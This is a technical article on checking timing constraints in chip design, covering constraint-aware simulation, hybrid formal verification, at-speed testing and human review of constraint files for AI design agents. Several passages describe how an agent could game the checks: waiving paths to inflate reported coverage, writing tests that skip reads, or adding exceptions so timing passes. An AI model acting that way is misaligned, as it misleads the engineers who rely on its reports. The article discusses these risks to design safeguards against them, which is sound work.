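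An X can also disappear as it propagates. When the condition of a Verilog `if` statement is X, the simulator takes the `else` branch as though the condition were false, so the unknown value becomes a definite one. Baek and colleagues therefore turn on a setting that preserves the X through such statements.

Constraint-aware simulation tests the exception itself, so the result doesn't depend on how slow the path is. Tests on the FPGA boards that Itoh and Kadomoto's agents used would miss a wrong exception if the path were fast enough on that board, but the simulator reports it. However, the simulator counts cycles, not nanoseconds, so it can't be used to check whether a clock period should be 1.00 or 1.10 ns or whether a port delay is right.

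For a false path, Semiconductor Engineering suggests an arbitrarily long delay, perhaps 100 cycles. With that delay, the false path from `src` to `dst` would fail at the first capture after a change. A configuration register would pass if the test software writes it well before the rest of the circuit uses it.

Buses that cross between unrelated clocks are harder. *A New Approach to Easily Resolve the Hidden Timing Dangers*, a set of slides by Dassa and Mirsky of Intel, describes a scheme in which the sender keeps the data stable for at least three cycles of the receiving clock while a separate signal passes through a synchroniser and triggers the read. Designers usually declare the whole crossing a false path, which sets no limit on delay, but the data has only about two receiving cycles to arrive. If even one bit takes longer, the receiver stores wrong data, and ordinary RTL simulation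 can't reveal the error. A 100-cycle rule would flag every crossing of this type, including those with short wires.

### The Samsung and Cadence framework

Telang and colleagues presented the fullest description of such a system at DVCon, a conference on design verification. Their framework runs the RTL with the constraint file from synthesis and uses the cell library to match gate names to RTL names. It handles each kind of constraint differently:

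- **Multicycle paths:** If an exception allows three cycles but the destination changes after one, the simulator delays the value by the other two and lets the test continue. A failure means that either the exception or the RTL is wrong.
- **False paths and clock groups:** The simulator puts an X on the path for a set time, for example ten cycles, and watches whether it affects the destination.
- **Case analysis:** The simulator checks that a signal declared constant never changes during the test.

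The paper lists seven findings, five of which concern constraints. One is the pair of missing generated clocks described earlier. In another, a multicycle exception started at the register `out_pos`, but the multiplexer was passing on the output of `out_neg`, so the path in use had no exception. The other three were errors about clocks: two related clocks declared asynchronous, two unrelated clocks treated as related, and a path treated as a crossing although it had the same clock at both ends. The remaining two findings were a crossing that couldn't recover from a glitch and a confirmation that a synchroniser worked. Declaring related clocks asynchronous is probably the most important case for judging a design agent, because it removes every path between the two clocks from STA.

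Telang and colleagues claim that the framework cut runtime by about 55% compared with gate-level simulation, increased coverage by about 50% and cut debugging time by 80%. They present these figures as "targeted achievements" and give no supporting counts. The 80% figure is also inconsistent with the reported drop in debugging time from one or two days to less than half an hour, which would be a reduction of well over 90%. A typical block had about 20 multicycle paths, 15 false paths and 8 asynchronous clock paths, but they don't report how many of these the tests exercised. The findings are good evidence that the method catches real errors, but they give little indication of how many it misses.

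The framework also has a filter that an agent could abuse. To reduce false alarms, it lists every signal that stays unchanged for 20 cycles or more, and engineers can waive the ones they confirm as static. At 1 GHz, 20 cycles last 20 ns, so a mode register that software changes every microsecond would make the list. Waiving it would switch off the test for every exception that starts there.

### Fewer tests for the same coverage

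Baek and colleagues measured which exception paths their tests exercised. Their processor block had 37 exception commands that affected 82,554 paths, and they tried the method on a smaller block inside it with 387. They drew a table with a row for each source and a column for each destination, and listed in each cell the tests that exercised that path. The existing tests covered 40.83% of the paths. A later snapshot, taken before the work was finished, looked like this:

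| Status | Paths |
|---|---|
| Exercised by a test | 309 |
| Waived | 50 |
| In progress | 16 |
| Not covered | 12 |

The snapshot lists coverage as 92.76%, which is only possible if the 50 waived paths count as covered. The tests exercised 79.8% of the paths. An agent that could waive paths could therefore raise its reported coverage without running any tests.

With the table complete, a program chose the cheapest set of tests that still covered every path. Let xᵢ be 1 if the team keeps test i and 0 if it drops it. The program minimises

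w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weight wᵢ depends on the test's running time and on how many paths it covers that other tests don't. For every path, at least one of the tests that exercise it must have xᵢ = 1. This condition kept coverage at 100% while the set shrank from 78 tests to 19 and the running time from 27 hours to 10. The table also helped with gate-level simulation, where one well-chosen test exercised 203 exception paths instead of one.

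The condition requires only that some test exercise each path once. In the published table, tests 6, 15, 43 and 78 all cover the same group of paths. Suppose only test 43 raises `urgent`, the input that breaks the two-cycle exception, at the wrong moment. The program could drop test 43, the only test that exposes the error, and still report 100% coverage. The small set makes sense for frequent runs while the RTL is changing, as long as the full set runs before anyone accepts the exceptions.

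The study also shows how easily engineers can dismiss a real warning. Baek and colleagues treat messages from failing tests as serious and often waive those from passing tests as false alarms. One waived message concerned a false path between two clocks that were tied together at the top level of the chip. They call the constraint redundant, but if both registers run on the same clock, the path between them is an ordinary one-cycle path, and the exception has removed a timing check it may need. A passing test doesn't rule out a timing problem on that path unless the data was changing at the time.

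They have evaluated the method on only a few blocks so far. They are now working on a memory controller with 64,202 exception paths, and they expect tables with thousands of rows and columns to be hard to use.

### Proving some exceptions and simulating the rest

Hybrid verification combines simulation with formal proof. The tool in Synopsys' patent sorts exceptions into three groups. It checks some from the circuit's connections alone and tries to prove others, mainly multicycle paths. Engineers correct the errors it finds. For the remaining exceptions, it generates assertions or similar monitors that run in the team's own testbench.

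The discussion of formal proof described a false path from F through the AND gate and the OR gate. The monitor for this path reports an error if F and the signal at the end of the path both change while X is 1 and Y is 0. A formal tool would have to prove that this can never happen, whereas the monitor only checks whether it does.

For the two-cycle path with the enable, the check fits on one line:

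```
assert property (@(posedge clk) $changed(src) |-> !en);
```

It requires `en` to be 0 at the first clock edge after `src` changes, so that `dst` doesn't capture. If a test raises `urgent` at the wrong moment, `en` is 1 at that edge and the simulator reports the exact time.

Vineeth B and Sachan used a hybrid flow on Intel's graphics chip. Their tool couldn't prove 72 multicycle exceptions for normal operation. These produced 6,602 assertions, which the team ran with all of its functional tests.

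| Result | Assertions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,494 | 22.6% |
| Failed | 154 | 2.3% |
| Never exercised | 4,954 | 75.0% |

Failed assertions identified the seven wrong exceptions among the 72 that proof had left as suspects. But three quarters of the assertions gave no result, even with the full set of tests on a commercial chip, and about two thirds gave no result in the later paper by Vineeth B and colleagues.

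The team reviewed the unexercised assertions by hand. In some cases the source register had never changed, so the designers had to decide whether it was really static, and either added it to the formal tool's assumptions or wrote another test. In others, the clock had never reached the source register, and they had to confirm that this was intended. The evidence for many of these exceptions is therefore an engineer's judgement that a signal doesn't change, rather than a test result.

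### Exceptions that no test exercises

If no test exercises an exception, the tests neither confirm nor refute it. A report of "no violations" looks the same whether the exception was never exercised or held a million times.

Even when a test exercises an exception, it shows that the exception holds only under the conditions the test created. Suppose `urgent` coincides with a change in `src` at random, once in 100,000 cycles on average. A simulation of 10,000 cycles has about a 10% chance of including this case, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 cycles.

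If the same agent writes both the exception and its tests, the tests are more likely to miss a mistake in the exception. For example, the agent might declare the multiplier a two-cycle path and then write tests that read the product only every fourth cycle, all of which would pass. It may have left out earlier reads because it believed they never happen, but an agent under pressure to clear a violation could also leave them out deliberately. The test files would look the same in both cases.

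Independent tests reduce this risk. The people responsible for the specification, or a separate agent that hasn't seen the exceptions, could write them. The tests could also use recorded traffic from real software, or the neighbouring block's actual RTL instead of a model the agent wrote. The design agent shouldn't be able to edit these tests or switch off the monitors, for the same reasons that apply to the constraint file.

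Coverage of the exceptions themselves would show where the tests are silent. The patent's flow includes such a report. To be useful for judging an agent, it should give at least these counts for each exception:

- how often the source changed
- how often the destination captured in the first cycle that the exception allows
- how often a reset, a mode change or another input that affects the enable occurred in between
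- whether someone waived the path, and who

A protected program has to produce the list of exceptions, so that an agent can't improve its coverage by leaving one out. The evaluator could also plant errors to check the tests. If it removes the enable from 20 two-cycle paths in copies of the design and the tests detect 12 of the changes, they would probably also miss many of the agent's own mistakes.

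### Testing manufactured chips at full speed

The last chance to catch a wrong exception is on the chip itself. In an at-speed scan test, a tester shifts chosen values into the registers through a slow serial chain, applies two clock edges one normal clock period apart, and shifts the results out. If the example path is too slow, `dst` holds the wrong value. Manufacturers use these tests to find chips with unusually slow gates or wires.

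However, the software that generates the tests normally reads the same timing exceptions as STA. *Using Timing Constraints For Generating At-Speed Test Patterns*, a 2006 Electronic Design article by two engineers at the tool maker Mentor Graphics, explains why. The serial chain can put the registers into states that never occur in normal use, and these states can activate a false path. A good chip would then fail the test, so the software marks the affected results as X, which the tester ignores.

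If an agent wrongly declares the path from `src` to `dst` false, the exception removes the path from STA and then from the chip's speed test. Electronic Design describes a method that masks a test result only when the test pattern activates the exempt path. This raised test coverage by between 1% and more than 16% compared with cruder masking, but the method does not check whether the exceptions are correct.

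Engineers could generate extra test patterns with a suspect exception removed and run them on a few sample chips. A failure would show that the path takes longer than one cycle, but not that the exception is wrong, because a valid two-cycle path would fail in the same way. Running the product's real software at full speed is a more direct test, especially on a hot chip at low voltage. If the chip fails at 1 GHz and works at 900 MHz, some path that the software uses is probably too slow. Finding that path can take a long time.

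Fixing a timing violation after the chip has been made is expensive, because changing the circuit means manufacturing the chip again. Baek and colleagues write that setup and hold violations found only during silicon testing have forced companies to remanufacture chips and have significantly delayed product launches. They don't name the chips or attribute the violations to wrong constraints.

There seems to be no public account of a named chip failing because of a wrong timing constraint. Telang and colleagues come closest, writing that they evaluated their framework on timing problems that had already occurred in silicon, but they name no product and don't say which of their seven findings came from those problems. Dassa and Mirsky describe how false paths on clock crossings cause silicon bugs, but they give no specific case. Intel's timing guide describes exempting the paths between a synchroniser's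 registers as a common mistake and warns of intermittent failures.

In *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects*, Jeff (2021) warned customers of Efabless, which organised shared manufacturing runs, that the OpenLane tools had reported some designs as successfully completed despite timing problems such as hold violations. Those designs might not work, and customers on the first two runs could no longer correct them. Efabless' *Checking MPW Submissions for Timing Violations* (2021) links the problem to how the tools estimated wire delays and identified violations after layout, not to the constraint files.

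## The case for human review of every constraint change

Simulation and formal proof can't settle a clock target or a port delay, because people set those numbers by agreement. Reviewers can also find out things that aren't in the design files. If an exception depends on a mode register staying constant while the chip runs, a reviewer can ask the software team whether any driver writes to it. If an agent proposes a longer clock period, the reviewer can ask whoever promised the customer 1 GHz whether a slower clock is acceptable.

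Supporters of human review want a person to approve every change to the constraint file, whatever the tools report. That person should know the specification and the neighbouring blocks, and should be accountable if the chip fails. The other safeguards already depend on human judgment, because someone has to write the protected file, approve the formal tool's assumptions, and decide whether a register that never changed in any test is really static.

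The failure of NASA's infrared telescope WIRE, soon after its launch on 4 March 1999, supports independent review in general. The cause was a defect in an FPGA design rather than a wrong constraint. Figueiredo and Li (2014), in *Design for Review*, report that the investigators considered design review the best opportunity to have caught the error.

### From comparison to decision

A review starts by comparing the new constraints with the last approved version. A text comparison finds the edited lines but can understate their effect. The processor's constraint file stores the clock period as a variable and uses it to calculate both port delays, so replacing `set period 625` with `set period 675.7` edits one line but changes three constraints. The reviewer should therefore also compare the constraints that the timing tool has loaded. Intel's *Constraint Diagnostics* lists a command for reporting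 these, Report SDC. Intel's *Iteratively Modifying Constraints* (2025) tells engineers to clear the old constraints from the tool by resetting the design before they reread an edited file.

The reviewer then lists every exception with the paths it covers. By default, Altera's exception report covers only setup checks, shows only the worst path for each exception and leaves out clock groups. A fuller listing takes two commands:

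```
report_exceptions -setup -report_clock_groups -npaths 0 -detail path_summary
report_exceptions -hold  -report_clock_groups -npaths 0 -detail path_summary
```

Setting the number of paths to 0 lists them all, which can be slow on a large design. The listing exposes exceptions that look small in a text comparison. Altera_Forum's *altera set_false_path summary*, a forum thread, quotes this line from a user's file:

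```
set_false_path -from [get_clocks {*}] -to [get_clocks {*}]
```

The line exempts every path from any clock to any clock, which the reply in the thread describes as close to everything in the design. Almost any circuit would pass timing with that line in the file.

The reviewer next checks the ignored constraints and the unconstrained endpoints. Altera's `-ignored` option lists exceptions that match no path, contain errors or are overridden by other exceptions. Some of these are harmless, but an ignored limit can mean a missing check, as with the 5 ns maximum delay on the Gray-coded bus.

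One report isn't enough to check for unconstrained endpoints. Knug, a user of Intel's forum, marked the paths from an input port as false paths. The report of unconstrained paths then listed nothing, but a separate timing check still warned that the port had no input delay. Knug was ignoring the warning. That may be fine for a port whose timing doesn't matter, but on a data port the warning could be the only sign in the two reports that nobody had set the delay.

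Endpoints can also lose their constraints when nobody has edited the constraint file. *validation check report*, a tutorial page at billauer.co.il, gives the example of a PLL, where the tools usually, but not always, create constraints for the output clocks automatically. The reviewer should therefore compare the number of unconstrained endpoints with the number from the last approved run, even if the file has not changed.

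The reviewer then reruns timing analysis without the new exceptions to see which violations they hide. For false paths, Altera's exception report already gives the slack each path would have without the exception. For other types of exception, the reviewer can load the last approved constraint file and analyse the same layout again.

All the new exceptions have to be removed at the same time to show whether they hide a violation. Suppose an agent applies both a false-path exception and a two-cycle exception to the example path. If only one is removed, the other still applies and the report stays clean. Removing both reveals the slack of −0.10 ns.

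The result also depends on which constraints the tools used to build the layout. If the tools had the two-cycle exception, they may have let the signal arrive at 1.50 ns. The required time without the exception is still 0.90 ns, so the rerun would show a slack of −0.60 ns. If the exception were wrong, the finished chip would miss its deadline by that amount. If the reviewer rejects the exception, the tools must rebuild the layout.

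For each exception, the reviewer needs a reason, an owner and evidence. The reason should be a falsifiable statement about the circuit or the specification. The owner is an engineer who knows that part of the design and will answer questions about it later. The reviewer should be able to reproduce the evidence, such as a proof with its list of assumptions. The old constraint applies until the reviewer approves the new one.

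### A review record for the example path

Suppose `src` and `dst` both load on the enable `en`, but the approved file has no multicycle exception, so the path fails by 0.10 ns. An agent proposes a setup multiplier of 2 and a hold multiplier of 1. The table below shows two invented records for the same pair of constraint lines.

| | Approved version | Rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| Paths covered | 1 start point, 1 endpoint | 1 start point, 1 endpoint |
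| Setup slack before and after | −0.10 ns, +0.90 ns | −0.10 ns, +0.90 ns |
| Hold slack before and after | +0.87 ns, +0.87 ns | +0.87 ns, +0.87 ns |
| Reason | Both registers load only when `en` is 1, and `en` is never 1 in two consecutive cycles | The path fails by 0.10 ns and needs a second cycle |
| Evidence | A formal proof from reset, with no assumptions about the inputs; 48,000 changes of `src` in simulation, none followed by a capture at the next edge | Timing reports from before and after the change |
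| Owner | The engineer responsible for the block | None |
| Reviewer's question | Will the next version need a result every cycle? | What gives the path a second cycle? |
| Answer | No, the specification asks for one every second cycle | None |
| Decision | Approved for this version of the RTL; repeat the proof if the logic around `en`, `src` or `dst` changes | Rejected; the one-cycle check remains |

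The rejected version gives a true reason, that the path fails by 0.10 ns, but a path with no enable could fail by the same amount. The two timing reports show only that the exception removes the violation, which a wrong exception would also do. Rejecting the proposal doesn't mean the path has only one cycle. The agent can resubmit the proposal with the enable as its reason, or make the logic faster.

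In the approved version, a program could have checked everything except the question about the next version of the design. If the team were planning to add the `urgent` input, the exception would be valid now but wrong after the next RTL change. The reviewer might then reasonably ask for a faster circuit even though the proof had succeeded.

### How design teams review constraints now

Several teams split responsibility for the constraints on Intel's graphics chip. Vineeth B and Sachan describe a full-chip timing team that supplied the constraint file and reviewed two lists of problems, one of constraints that matched nothing in the RTL and one of clock warnings. The engineers corrected the critical problems and wrote waivers for the rest. RTL designers helped investigate the exceptions that failed in simulation.

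Vineeth B and Sachan report that by the final RTL milestone, the chip had no clock propagation issues and every constraint matched the RTL. Since the engineers had waived the less serious problems, these figures mean that every problem had been either fixed or waived. A later reviewer would need to see the waivers to know how many problems remained.

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center relies more on independent reviewers. According to Figueiredo and Li, the reviewers should receive the design a week before the critical review, along with its synthesis constraints and worst-case timing results for ports, internal paths and clock crossings. The reports must come from the exact version of the source code that the designers deliver. The reviewers should also get the calculations behind the designers' interface timing diagrams, because they could find an unjustified port delay in those calculations.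 The lead reviewer works through every issue with the designers before clearing the design for flight.

OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, publishes its sign-off checklists. Its *Ibex Processor Core Checklist* marks the setup of clock-crossing checks as waived because no such flow existed for the block, and defers the checks to sign-off of the whole chip. This is sensible, but someone then has to make sure the later check takes place. The checklist also marks the code-quality check as done, with a note that its waivers are not final. The last design stage in OpenTitan's *Ascon Checklist* has entries for the reviewers' names and the sign-off date.

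A checklist can also allow a shortfall without anyone changing the constraints. Open Se Cura's *Signoff Checklist* accepts FPGA synthesis results within 10% of the target frequency. Under such a rule, the example block would pass at 909 MHz against a target of 1 GHz, and its three violations would stay in the report for a later stage.

Waiver files are the closest existing equivalent to a justification record. In AMD's Vivado software, waivers apply to checks of clock crossings, design rules and design methodology, not to the timing report. AMD's *Generating and Waiving Design Checks* (2025) explains that a waived violation disappears from the results of these checks. The software records who created the waiver and when, with a short description. AMD tells engineers to review all waivers to confirm they still suit the current design.

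These records can contain little detail. The description is mandatory, but a short example script in AMD's *Creating Waivers from a Violation Object* (2025) attaches just "Safe by protocol" to every violation of one type that starts in a certain module, without naming the protocol. The software also fills in the user's name, but that field remains editable, according to AMD's *Creating Waivers from the GUI* (2023).

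A waiver can also outlast the conditions under which someone approved it. For two of AMD's timing-related checks, the waiver ignores the slack value. If an engineer waives a warning at −0.6 ns of slack, the waiver still hides it when the slack worsens to −2.0 ns, although the violation remains in the timing report. A reviewer should run these checks with the waivers visible. The checking tool described in Aldec's *Using Waivers to Skip Irrelevant Violations* can do this and print the comment on each waiver.

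Some tools keep a history of the constraints too. Intel's *Evaluate SDC-on-RTL Constraints* (2024) describes a Constraint Propagation Report, which lists in order every change to a constraint during compilation and the reason for it. The report helps when a constraint changes unexpectedly between RTL and layout, but it doesn't record why an engineer believed a path had two cycles.

That belief can get lost as the file moves through a project. *Reducing Errors and Iterations with an Enhanced Timing Constraints Signoff Flow* (Battu and Chugh, 2024) says that constraints go through many iterations as they pass between teams, and that the design intent should survive. The article promotes a Synopsys product, but the problem is real. A team that receives `set_multicycle_path 2` without a reason can keep or delete the line, but can't easily tell whether it is still true.

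### Keeping an agent's proposals out of the approved file

These procedures assume that engineers write the constraints. A team that uses a design agent could adapt them by keeping two files:

- `signoff.sdc` contains the approved constraints. The agent can read it but not change it.
- `proposed.sdc` contains the agent's proposals, each with its reason and evidence.

During development, the timing tool would load both files, so the agent could see what each proposal does. The final run would load only `signoff.sdc`, in a clean environment that the agent can't write to, much as TicTacBench does with its fixed constraints. A reviewer would copy each proposal they accept into `signoff.sdc`, so an unapproved exception could never make the final report clean.

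Intel's guide contains a partial precedent. It recommends separating constraints that stay the same throughout compilation from those that engineers are still changing. But this separation is for convenience, and the same engineers can edit both groups.

The agent's waivers need the same treatment as its exceptions. Vivado saves waivers in design checkpoints and restores them when it loads a checkpoint, so the final run would have to discard any restored waivers and load an approved list instead.

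The agent also needs its own user account. Vivado records a waiver under the user ID running the tools unless the command gives another name. If the agent works in an engineer's account, its waivers will appear to be the engineer's. The name can also be edited, so it doesn't prove approval. Only the reviewer's account should be able to change the approved file.

This arrangement has a drawback when the reviewer is slow. If the tools spend two days building a layout around a proposed exception and the reviewer then rejects it, the final run may show a larger violation than the one the agent was trying to fix. Reviewers would have to decide on important exceptions before layout starts, or accept that some layouts will be discarded.

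### When the file is too long to read

The obvious objection is that there are too many constraints to review. The graphics chip that Vineeth B and Sachan describe had nearly two million. At one minute each, a single reviewer would need about 16 years of full-time work to read them once, and a minute is not long enough to trace an enable signal through the RTL.

Synopsys writes in its patent on hybrid verification that designers typically review exceptions by hand, a process prone to error, especially on complex chips. *Accelerating and Improving FPGA Design Reviews Using Analysis Tools*, a conference presentation, calls manual RTL reviews "inefficient and not scalable" and adds that they are done under schedule and budget pressure. Both sources promote automated checks, but the arithmetic supports their claims.

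Wrong exceptions can also be so rare that reviewers stop paying attention. On the same chip, Intel's engineers found seven wrong multicycle exceptions among 21,743, or about one in 3,100. After the first few hundred, many reviewers would probably start to approve anything that looked familiar. There seem to be no published figures on how many wrong exceptions human reviewers catch, which is a serious gap in the case for relying on them.

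A design agent adds another difficulty, because the reason it gives can be well written but wrong. Suppose it declares the paths from `src` to be false paths and explains that `src` is a configuration register that software writes only at power-up. If `src` actually changes every second cycle, a reviewer can't tell that from the text of the record.

A protected program can count how often `src` changes in simulation and add the count to the record. If the count is 48,000, the explanation is wrong, but if it is zero, the reviewer still has to ask the software team.

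The reviewer can ask fewer such questions by approving patterns instead of single lines. Forty configuration registers may all depend on the claim that software writes them only while the block is idle. One person can check that claim with the software team, while a program lists the registers that match the pattern `cfg_*` and flags any that change during operation. This check would catch `cfg_count_reg`, the counter that matches the pattern by accident. Altera's reachability report can identify other patterns that may be too broad.

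Another way to save time is to start with the exceptions that hide violations. For false paths, Altera's command can produce the list:

```
report_exceptions -false_path -less_than_slack 0 -detail summary
```

Suppose an agent proposes 300 exceptions, and the rerun shows that 250 of them hide no violation. The reviewer can send those 250 back as unnecessary. If 38 of the remaining 50 share two reasons and the other 12 each have a separate reason, the reviewer has 14 reasons to check instead of 300 exceptions.

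However, ranking by hidden slack could put hundreds of legitimate synchroniser exceptions above the example path and its −0.10 ns, because paths between unrelated clocks often have very large negative slack. Altera's `-intra_clock` and `-asynch_clock` options separate paths within one clock from paths between unrelated clocks. A reviewer looking for exceptions that hide slow logic would start with the paths within one clock.

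The ranking also changes with the layout. A path with +0.02 ns of hidden slack in one layout can fail in the next if an exception allows the tools to slow it down. The reviewer has to repeat the ranking after each new layout, or at least before sign-off.

Checking a random sample of exceptions can't replace reviewing all of them. If a reviewer checks 300 random exceptions and finds no mistakes, up to about 1% of the file could still be wrong at the 95% confidence level, which is 5,000 exceptions in a file of 500,000.

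The most persuasive reply is to have people review only what tools can't check. Programs can check the enables, the dividers and the synchronisers, while people would review the clock targets, the port delays, the claims about software and the assumptions behind each proof. Part of this is manageable even on a large chip. The Intel graphics chip had a little over 600 master clocks, so reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 100 hours.

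This drops the requirement that a person read every changed line, but a person would still be responsible for every kind of claim in the file. It also fits the experience with Design Conductor 2.0, where human review was the main bottleneck.

Designers can also reduce the reviewer's work by building circuits that need fewer constraints. *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2010, gives an example with separate timing constraints for the input, internal and output paths. Placing registers at the ports reduces the three constraints to one. The registers add a clock cycle of delay at each port, but the reviewer has only one number to compare with the specification.
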